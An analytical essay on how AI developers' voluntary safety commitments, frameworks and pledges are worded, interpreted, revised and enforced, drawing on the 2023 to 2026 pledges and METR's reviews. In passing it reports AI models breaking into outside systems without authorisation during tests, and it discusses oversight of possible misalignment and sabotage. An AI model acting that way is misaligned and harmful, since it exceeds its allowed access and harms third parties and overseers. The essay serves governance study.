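# Interpreting and Enforcing AI Developers' Voluntary Commitments

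## What have AI developers promised, and in what words?

In AI governance, a voluntary commitment is an AI developer's public statement that it will act in a way no law requires. These developers are mostly the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, that train the most capable general-purpose systems, known as frontier models. Since 2023 these companies have told governments and the public that they will test their models for dangerous abilities, let outsiders check, publish policies on severe risks and, in some cases, stop if they cannot make a model safe.

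AI developers' promises came before binding rules partly because legislation is slow. DWT's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a law firm's note to its clients, described binding American rules as some way off and the companies' commitments as providing "some measure of accountability" in the meantime. How much accountability the promises provide depends on their wording, which varies a good deal. Some are joint pledges to a government, others are in policies that each company writes for itself, and the most loosely worded are in charters and interviews.

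### Joint pledges to governments

In July 2023 the Biden White House announced commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the fact sheet in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. The text of the pledge, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), opens with a broad "duty to make sure their products are safe" before companies introduce them. The specific commitments are narrower. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) summarises the first as a commitment to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems", which means attacking a system on purpose to find out how it fails. This wording doesn't commit companies to any particular response to what they find. A company that found a serious flaw through red-teaming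 and released the model anyway would still have done the red-teaming it promised, though it would hardly have met the broader duty to make sure its products are safe.

Jeff Zients, then White House chief of staff, acknowledged that the 2023 pledge had no defined recourse if a company fell short, according to KSL's *Top AI developers commit to security testing, clear labeling of AI-generated content*. He promised to use "every lever that we have in the federal government" to enforce it, but did not say which ones.

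The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed in May 2024, at a summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in Seoul. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* counted 16 companies, a wider group than the American seven that included Mistral AI, Cohere, Samsung, Naver, G42 from the Gulf and Zhipu.ai from China. More organisations joined later, according to the British government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The commitments went further than those of 2023. According to the law firm Freshfields' summary, *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each company agreed to publish a safety framework, to set out in it the level of risk it would consider "intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model if "mitigations cannot keep risks below those thresholds". The companies also agreed to release the details of their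 thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025. This last promise is very clear, and outsiders can easily check whether each company published the details in time.

The newest joint pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not a reference to a future system beyond human ability. The accord is one page of text and one page of signatures. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Trump also signed. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined the 2023 pledge, did not sign.

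The Accord contains four undertakings, or "layers of controls and audits". *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reproduces most of their wording. None of the undertakings had a date, but on 3 December the six companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some dates, which Stan (2026) listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

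| Undertaking in the Accord, September 2026 | Date agreed in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| "Robust internal controls" to monitor the capabilities and alignment of models (roughly, whether they behave as their makers intend), and to ensure that they do not hack | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team to check that the controls are "operating as intended" and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
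| An "independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls are operating as intended | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board of directors to oversee the work and receive the reports | "Aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

The auditors have no deadline, as Stan points out. The phrase "operating as intended" is a less obvious weakness. The company designs the controls, so its own intentions set the standard, and an auditor could truthfully report that weak controls were operating as intended.

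The Accord names no enforcer and states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and that an overseer would follow within days (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The task force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs, has since taken up some of that role by pressing for dates, but the pledges remain voluntary.

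It seems to have been unclear even whether the document requires the four layers or only recommends them. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) describes the text as "mandating" them, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says companies "should" establish them, and *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) calls them recommendations. The document's closing lines favour the firmer reading, since they say that it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law some day but that, required or not, "each of our companies are committed to doing this". However, Deutscher also found that the companies already had several of the practices in place, so part of their promise was only to continue them.

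### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's own published policy on severe risks. The best known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published that December. Both companies have since revised them. A California law, SB 53, now requires large developers to publish such a framework and follow it. The details differ by company, but the frameworks usually work in four linked steps.

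It starts with a capability threshold, which describes an ability that the company thinks would make a model dangerous without extra precautions. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat.

The next step is to evaluate the model against that threshold. Nobody can do this directly, since it would mean seeing whether novices build weapons. Companies therefore use substitutes: question sets on laboratory methods, trials in which people attempt harmless parts of the task with and without the model, and attacks by specialist red-teamers. Someone then has to judge what the results imply about the model's real ability. A model may score badly because it lacks the skill or because the testers failed to draw it out, and a high score on written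 questions may be weak evidence of what a novice could do in a laboratory.

If the company concludes that the model has crossed the threshold, the framework calls for particular safeguards. These usually include filters that block dangerous answers, monitoring for misuse, and security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). OpenAI's 2025 version required a model at the "High" level to have sufficient safeguards before release. A model at the next level up, "Critical", also needed them during development.

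In the last step, the company is supposed to hold back the release or stop training if the safeguards are not ready. Anthropic's original policy included a commitment to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, and the Seoul pledge not to "develop or deploy" above an intolerable level of risk has the same structure. This step gives the others their force, but it also depends on all of them. If the people reading the test results decide that the model is still below the threshold, the company does not have to add safeguards or halt.

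### Charters and executives' statements

The remaining promises are looser in form, though some are striking. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to help a competitor win under certain conditions, which few companies in any industry have done publicly. If a "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project came close to building artificial general intelligence (a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project".

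Executives also make commitments when they speak. On the day of the Accord, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the broadcaster CNBC, "We are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model." OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model the day before, according to Rugaber and colleagues. Altman also said that the company would delay its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The two statements differ in a way that matters in law. The remark about pacing is not quite a promise, because it describes what OpenAI is doing now and could be false on the day Altman makes it, whereas the statement about the listing can only be broken later.

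### Five things that pass for vagueness

Some critics complained about the Accord's "vague, broad language", in the words of Rugaber and colleagues. The complaint seems fair, but "vague" covers at least five different features of wording, and an outsider needs different information for each to judge whether a commitment was kept.

One of them is open texture, the property of a word that has clear cases but leaves others undecided. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who took the term from Friedrich Waismann, illustrated it with a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly keeps out cars, but it is unclear whether it keeps out bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. A dictionary cannot settle this, because the meaning of "vehicle" was never fixed for those cases. Hart thought that no drafter could eliminate open texture entirely, because people who write rules cannot foresee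 every combination of facts and have not decided what they would want in the cases they did not foresee.

The Accord's commitment that models "do not hack" is open in the same way. Some recent incidents clearly count as hacking. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four instances of its Claude models entering other organisations' systems without authorisation after reaching the internet from test environments. Reading a public web page is clearly not hacking. But suppose an AI agent, told to repair a piece of software, finds a password that a colleague left in a file and uses it to log in to a server nobody mentioned. Even with complete logs, a reader could not settle whether that was hacking without a ruling on what the clause covers, based on its purpose or on earlier cases, from somebody with the authority to give one.

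Ambiguity is a different problem, in which the words have two fairly definite meanings and the reader does not know which one applies. The same clause of the Accord is an example. Companies are to implement controls "to ensure that their models do not hack". On one reading, they have promised a result, and any hack by a model is a breach. On the other, they have promised controls that aim at that result, and a hack that gets past decent controls is an accident rather than a breach. Reporters have paraphrased the clause both ways without remarking on the difference. Mascellino wrote that companies should ensure that their models do not hack, and Deutscher wrote that they should implement systems able to block models from launching cyberattacks. The signatories have already disclosed so many such incidents that the first reading would quickly put several of them in breach, which is perhaps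 a reason to doubt that they meant it.

The 2023 White House commitments are ambiguous about which models they cover. The think tank CNAS (2023) pointed out that, where the commitments mention particular systems, they apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". If "current" means July 2023, they cover nearly every flagship model released since. If it means the day of release, a company whose new model is slightly behind its best rival's has no obligations under these commitments for that model. The document lists GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of models then available, which favours the fixed date but doesn't quite prove it. Evidence of what the parties meant, such as drafts, negotiating notes or a later clarification, could resolve this kind of ambiguity, leaving only ordinary questions of fact.

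Reserved discretion is wording that lets the promisor judge whether, when or how the promise applies. In Freshfields' summary of the Seoul commitments, the thresholds are those at which risks "would be deemed by it", meaning the company, to be intolerable. It is much harder for an outsider to dispute what a company deems intolerable than to dispute its view of what counts as a hack, because the company's own opinion is the test of what it deems intolerable. A developer could set its threshold absurdly high and still comply with that part of the text. An outsider can still ask whether the company formed a view at all, held it honestly and acted on it, but the evidence on the last two points is mostly in internal records. Altman's condition for the stock-market listing also reserves discretion, since it depends on OpenAI's own judgment of when it is confident.

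Hedged verbs reduce what a company has to do to keep its promise. In the December statement on the Accord, as quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post, the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor" by 31 December 2026, but each "will aim to have" its board committee meet by 31 January 2027. A company that misses the auditor deadline has broken its promise, but one that misses the committee date may have kept its promise if it tried to meet it. Judging whether it tried would require knowing whether it had appointed the directors, whether anyone had called a meeting, and what got in the way. The September text committed the companies to a committee without hedging but gave no date, so neither document sets a firm date for the committee to meet.

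Finally, an escape clause lifts or relaxes a promise if some event occurs. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allowed the company to lower its own requirements if another developer released a system with "High" or "Critical" capability and without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI had to confirm that this had happened, publicly acknowledge the change, judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. A reader needs to know whether the release took place and whether OpenAI met each condition. The public acknowledgement is easy to check, but the judgement about overall risk is again reserved discretion. This clause is still arguably easier to police than an unconditional promise of "robust" controls, even though escape clauses look like the most cynical of the five.

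### Meaning, authority and consequence

Suppose one of the Accord's signatories discloses in spring 2027 that its model broke into another company's servers during a test. Deciding whether the signatory broke its promise would mean answering three separate questions.

The first question is what the words mean, namely whether the companies promised a result or only controls, and whether this intrusion was a hack. The second is who may decide that. The Accord does not give the final decision to any of the candidates, which include the company itself, its board committee, the auditor it pays, the task force and a court. The third is what follows from a breach. The Accord sets no consequences, so any would have to come from elsewhere, such as contract law, consumer protection law, a statute or the company's own investors.

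Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. If a signatory has no external auditor on 1 January 2027, the meaning of the promise will be clear and anyone with the facts will be able to see the breach, but the Accord will attach no consequence to it. In a lawsuit, by contrast, money may depend on the meaning of a word that the two sides interpret differently in good faith.

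## Who decides what a safety policy means, and who can change it?

The companies' own safety frameworks are clearer than the Accord about who decides what they require. At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, management decides. The companies differ in who advises management, who could overrule it and how much outsiders can see.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, puts one staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, in charge of "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". The same officer proposes changes to the policy, approves decisions to develop or deploy models, and receives reports that the company has broken the policy. Compliance officers elsewhere often hold a similar mix of duties, but this mix means that the person who applies a rule may also have drafted it.

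Decisions start with a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Staff experts assess the models and draft the report, and colleagues criticise it. The draft then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any development or release plans that follow from it. The board of directors learns of the decision afterwards, as does the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect some of the directors and have no financial stake in Anthropic.

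The board and the Trust have to approve a Risk Report only if "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Marginal risk analysis is the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other developers' models already pose. The policy does not specify who judges whether the argument played a major role, but presumably the two people who approve the report do. The board could replace the chief executive, but that is a much blunter power than a vote on a particular model.

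Anthropic publishes a redacted version of each report and discloses where it made redactions. Since July 2026 it has had to show the full text to at least 200 employees. Before that, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to see it. Anthropic says it made the change because some of the material is too sensitive to circulate widely in a growing firm. The change matters because the policy relies on employees who have read the full report to object if the public version is misleading.

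Anthropic employees who think the company has broken the policy can report it anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not answer to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, employees must be able to send it to at least one board member. The board receives a summary of complaints every quarter. If Anthropic finds that a complaint is justified and involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly, and it "may" tell the public. About once a year, an outside firm also reviews compliance, but only with the policy's main procedures.

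Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how much depends on the company's judgment. One way to cross it is for AI to double the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings progress that would otherwise have taken two. If the effective computing power behind models would normally grow ninefold in a year, doubling the pace means 81-fold growth (nine times nine). Anthropic therefore has to estimate how fast the field would have moved without AI's help, which nobody can observe. The threshold also covers a doubling that the company expects but that has not yet happened.

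Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, pointed out that Anthropic made two statements about this threshold in November 2026 that look contradictory. In the system card, the safety document that accompanies a model, for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company wrote that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later it amended its stock-market prospectus to report that the company had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models". Zinner concluded that both statements could be true, since the first is about a model and the second is about where the company's research is going.

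That seems right, but it doesn't settle when Anthropic must obtain a full external review. The policy requires one when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that the company concludes has crossed this threshold. If Anthropic has crossed the threshold but its newest released model has not, it is hard to tell whether the requirement applies yet. Under the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes that judgment.

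### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI separates advice from decisions more formally. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, can accept or reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. Employees can report suspected violations under the company's general policy on raising concerns. OpenAI also publishes a summary of its test results with each major release.

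In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) said the board committee has authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. State attorneys general have since taken an interest in how the committee works. Anthropic's policy does not expressly give its board similar power over individual releases. On paper, OpenAI has the stronger internal check, but its strength in practice depends on what the committee learns, and most of that information presumably comes from the managers whose decisions it reviews.

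Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is less specific about who makes decisions. It sets capability thresholds, called "critical capability levels". When a model reaches one, staff prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and a corporate governance body decides whether the case is adequate before general release. The February 2025 version named three internal councils as examples but did not specify which would decide in a given case, so an outsider who wanted to dispute a decision would not know who had made it. California's SB 53 now requires every large developer, including Google, to give staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic dangers and violations of the statute.

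Some companies now keep separate documents for their legal duties and their voluntary commitments. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, while its Preparedness Framework still covers practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also covers its statutory duties in a separate document. In principle, either company can therefore change its voluntary policy without changing the text that a regulator can enforce.

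### What outside reviewers can check

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports. In October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

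The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. They also saw examples, which Anthropic had left out of the public version, that made its monitoring of its models look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR worked only from the internal version of the report. It could judge whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from the evidence presented, but it could not check that evidence against the company's logs or look for anything the report omitted. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Readers know only from METR's own disclosure that Anthropic made no redactions and that METR changed none of its conclusions after receiving the company's comments.

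By then, Anthropic had announced different terms for future work. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, Anthropic said that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access" so that outsiders could understand the company's systems nearly as well as the company does. The six team members have company equipment, desks in Anthropic's offices and use of its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's conclusions but kept the right to redact non-public information. METR may disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

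Anthropic used its right to redact extensively in the first assessment under these terms, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which looked at how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this material was confidential and might help rival developers move faster. That reason is plausible, and arguably concerns safety as well as commercial interests. But the redactions mean the public has to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. That is probably better than having to trust Anthropic, which has far more at stake in the result.

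METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but disagreed with Anthropic about its early warning threshold, finding it plausible that the models had already crossed it. The policy did not oblige Anthropic to adopt this view. External reviewers publish comments, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decisions.

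Before the arrangement began, SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it could not work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges replied that METR is too small for the job and too close to Anthropic socially, noting that it shares a research centre with staff from AI companies. Gyges added that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

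The bluntness of the October review is some evidence against the charge that METR is too close to Anthropic, although it doesn't prove that METR would withstand pressure. The point about authority seems correct, because Anthropic can end METR's access, while a bank cannot remove its supervisor. Amodei appears to accept that voluntary access is not enough, since *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed making embedded evaluators part of federal-style legislation for all frontier developers.

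### How Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

The company can also rewrite the policy itself. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company must publish the new version, with a list of the changes, by the day it takes effect. By July 2026 there had been nine versions, five of them that year. Some amendments strengthened outside oversight. In April 2026, for instance, the Trust gained the power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers.

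The most disputed change was made when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the commitment to pause. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund traced how the commitment and its exceptions developed.

| Version | When Anthropic would hold back | When it could relax |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | If it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level | In an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe |
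| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to February 2026) | If it had not implemented measures that would keep risks acceptable | If another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0 onwards (from February 2026) | If it had a clear lead in highly capable models, or if all its competitors at that level had strong safety measures that it did not yet match | In other circumstances the policy does not require a pause |

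The old commitment was therefore never unconditional, and the second version had already widened the exception considerably. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in its May 2025 version, also allowed interim measures when the company could not put the required safeguards in place immediately. In 2026, however, Anthropic replaced its promise of a high standard, which it could lower if competitors were careless, with a promise of a lower one, which it will raise if competitors are careful or far behind. The more demanding measures, such as security able to stop a foreign state from stealing a model, are now recommendations for the whole industry.

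Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Williams and Freund report a second reason. Under the old policy, crossing a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a halt, so the people deciding whether a model had crossed it had a motive to conclude that it hadn't. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, added that the highest security standards are not currently achievable.

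Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real, but they object to the rewrite for several reasons. A company that broke a promise to pause by releasing an unsafe model would have faced a scandal, whereas one that publishes a report admitting high risk and then proceeds will probably attract less attention. Many people had understood the pause commitment as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them, so some now trust its other commitments less. Other companies might also use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

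The replacement measures rely heavily on self-assessment. One is a public roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic describes as goals to be graded openly rather than hard commitments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company completed, almost three months early, a goal on finding weaknesses in its own safeguards. The test was fairly concrete, since it compared Anthropic's findings with those of outside participants in its bug bounties, but Anthropic ran it.

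Williams and Freund nevertheless ended up more favourable than they began. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they thought it better to be honest about this than to keep a commitment the company would not follow.

Events since then support both sides to some extent. Anthropic declared in November that it had met its automated research threshold, as one would expect if the rewrite had removed a motive for denial. But the declaration also had much milder consequences for the company than it would have had under the old policy. Then on 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

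A company without a general commitment to pause can still pause, and Anthropic amended its policy in April 2026 to make clear that it remained free to do so. But such a company can also resume whenever it likes. Amodei's assurance that Anthropic "would stop" if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely has the same limit, since it depends on what the company believes.

### OpenAI's adjustment clause and Google's weapons pledge

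OpenAI did not need to rewrite its framework to gain similar flexibility, because the April 2025 version already had an escape clause that applies if a rival is less careful. The Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on safeguards and can recommend a delay, but leadership makes the final decision, as AiNews noted.

The condition that lower requirements must not meaningfully add to the overall risk seems weaker than it sounds. Once a rival's dangerous model is widely available, a second one may well add little risk, so the condition is easiest to meet in the situation that triggers the clause. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival is a firmer limit, though it ties OpenAI's minimum standard to the conduct of a less careful company. The defence of the clause is that OpenAI would give up its position by holding back alone, without making anyone much safer, which is close to Anthropic's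 argument for version 3.0.

The framework may change again. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI was preparing another version in August 2026, after an unreleased model had accessed outside systems during internal tests. The company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in the meantime. It was therefore revising the framework at about the time the strictest tier became relevant.

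Google's pledge on weapons had no such exception, but Google later removed the whole pledge. In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, the company published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose is to injure people. In February 2025 Google deleted the list and replaced it with more general commitments to human oversight, international law and human rights. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, cited global competition in AI to explain the change. They argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies with democratic values should work with governments to support national security.

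### Does a revisable promise commit anyone?

A promise is useful to other people because it rules something out. If a company can delete its commitment to pause just when it would have to pause, it is hard to see what the commitment ruled out. Anyone reassured by it was relying on the company's good intentions, which might have been the same without a document. Courts face a similar problem when a business reserves the right to change its terms unilaterally.

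Developers have sometimes amended a standard shortly before applying it. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic changed its policy so that its next security standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as employees able to steal a model. Eight days later it announced that it was applying the standard. Anthropic said that the dangers in question did not warrant that protection, partly because few employees could carry out such a theft. This may be correct, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether the company corrected the standard or lowered it in order to meet it.

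The argument for letting companies change their safety policies is that nobody can write a good one for technology that does not exist yet. Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a trigger for stronger safeguards. A year later the company concluded that this ability, at the level it had specified, did not call for them. It has also reworded its automated research threshold twice since version 3.0, once after readers noticed that the text could refer either to AI progress or to researchers' productivity. A company bound to its 2023 wording would have spent effort on the wrong dangers. Companies would also probably promise very little if they knew they could never amend their policies.

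This reply works well for tests, thresholds and lists of safeguards, where experience shows what was wrong with the original. It works less well for the commitment to stop, because whether a developer should hold back a model it considers unacceptably dangerous depends little on how the technology turns out. Anthropic says its view of competitors and of the prospects for regulation changed. That is partly new information, but the company had competitors in 2023 as well. Google's case is weaker still, because military uses of AI were the reason for its pledge, so it almost certainly foresaw them.

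A revisable policy still commits a company to something. Anthropic has in effect promised not to abandon its rules silently. It has undertaken to follow the current policy until it publishes a new version, and it has to get the board's approval and disclose what it changed. Williams and Freund could criticise the loss of the pause commitment in detail because both texts were public. But since Anthropic can publish a change on the day it takes effect, critics may have no chance to object beforehand. Its policy has no waiting period for amendments that weaken it, and no rule that the old text continues to govern models already in training. Either would preserve most of the flexibility the company needs.

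## How have disputes over the wording played out?

Outsiders have accused developers of breaking their own safety policies several times since 2025. Four of these disputes were largely about the policy's wording. One involved Anthropic and three involved OpenAI. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' safety policies, was among the accusers in all three OpenAI cases.

### Did a "High" cyber rating require safeguards against misalignment?

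OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model passed all three of the company's cyber tests, so OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached the "High" level in cybersecurity. As a precaution, the company treated it as High in cybersecurity, which it had not done with any earlier model.

A table in the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework lists the risks that come with each capability level alongside the safeguards. One entry for a High cyber rating reads "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment". It applies to "large-scale internal deployment" and refers to an appendix for details. Such safeguards are meant to stop a model from causing severe harm on its own initiative, such as by sabotaging research while the company's staff are using the model.

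The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI had anticipated the objection in a note in the system card, where it wrote that it had "recently realized" that its wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which is roughly the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the framework's column on risks, not in the one on safeguards.

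OpenAI's reading has some support in the text. The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", which suggests that each safeguard addresses a risk in the neighbouring column. Only one risk in that column clearly concerns misalignment, and it depends on autonomy. A model that cannot act alone for long arguably does not pose the risk that the safeguard is meant to address.

The text also gives the critics considerable support. The safeguard begins with "Require" and already has one condition, large-scale internal deployment, so OpenAI could easily have added autonomy as another. The best evidence is probably the appendix that the clause refers to, where OpenAI listed "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims it could use to show that its safeguards against misalignment were good enough. That would be odd to list if models without autonomy needed no such safeguards.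 It makes more sense if the requirement applies to every High cyber model that staff use on a large scale, and OpenAI can meet it by showing that the model cannot act alone.

This reading is awkward for OpenAI because the company conceded in the system card that it lacked robust tests of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. Its evidence was mixed. The model solved 12 of 15 scenarios in simulated computer networks, and OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". A US government testing centre saw the model produce new findings after tens of hours of analysis. But the model solved none of the multi-stage challenges in one of the test suites run by Irregular, a security firm.

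An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy on the substitute tests and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not be sure, because an earlier, weaker model already led benchmarks for autonomous work. OpenAI also seems to have handled uncertainty inconsistently. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but as lacking autonomy because its tests had not shown any.

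There was less disagreement about whether the safeguards were in place. OpenAI was monitoring its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal use.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher, writing from inside the Midas Project in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler agreed, and that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model ships. California's attorney general, who can enforce SB 53, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. OpenAI promised to state its intended meaning more explicitly in a later version of the framework.

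### How a court would read the clause if it were a contract

Courts have long handled cases where a document's authors and other people later disagree about its meaning. Three of the rules they use for contracts would be relevant to this dispute.

Under the plain meaning rule, a court begins with the words, read in the context of the whole document. If they have only one reasonable meaning, that meaning applies, regardless of what one side privately intended. Courts differ on how much other evidence they will consider at this stage. In California, a judge may look at outside evidence to see whether words that seem clear could reasonably have another meaning.

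The rule favours the critics' reading of the clause on misalignment. The safeguard has no autonomy condition, and the appendix treats a lack of autonomy as a way to satisfy the requirement. OpenAI's statement of its "intended meaning" would count for little by itself, because nobody outside the company could have known of that meaning. But the argument from the column headings is reasonable enough that a court might well find the clause ambiguous and consider other evidence.

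If both sides to a contract acted for years as though a clause meant one thing, a court will usually infer that it did. Conduct from before the dispute is much stronger evidence than explanations one side offers afterwards.

The rule is of little help here because OpenAI had never applied the clause to a High cyber model. The company had, however, treated models as High in biology since ChatGPT agent in July 2025. The framework's entry on long-range autonomy calls for a "misalignment" safeguards report if a model is High in any category, although it is unclear whether this applies only to models that have that autonomy. The critics would have a stronger case if OpenAI wrote such reports for its biology models regardless of how autonomous they were, and OpenAI would have a stronger case if it decided the reports were unnecessary. Its internal records would presumably show which it did. The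 note in the system card is weaker evidence because OpenAI wrote it while releasing the model, when it had an interest in the answer.

If the meaning is still uncertain, a court can interpret the clause against the party that drafted it. The reasoning is that the drafter could have been clearer and should not benefit from the ambiguity. Courts generally treat this as a last resort and apply it most readily when one side wrote the whole text and the other had no chance to negotiate.

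OpenAI wrote the whole framework, so calling its wording "ambiguous" would have been a risky defence in a contract case, because courts can interpret ambiguous terms against the drafter. The critics would probably win on the meaning of the clause, either because the wording plainly supports them or because the court would resolve the ambiguity in their favour.

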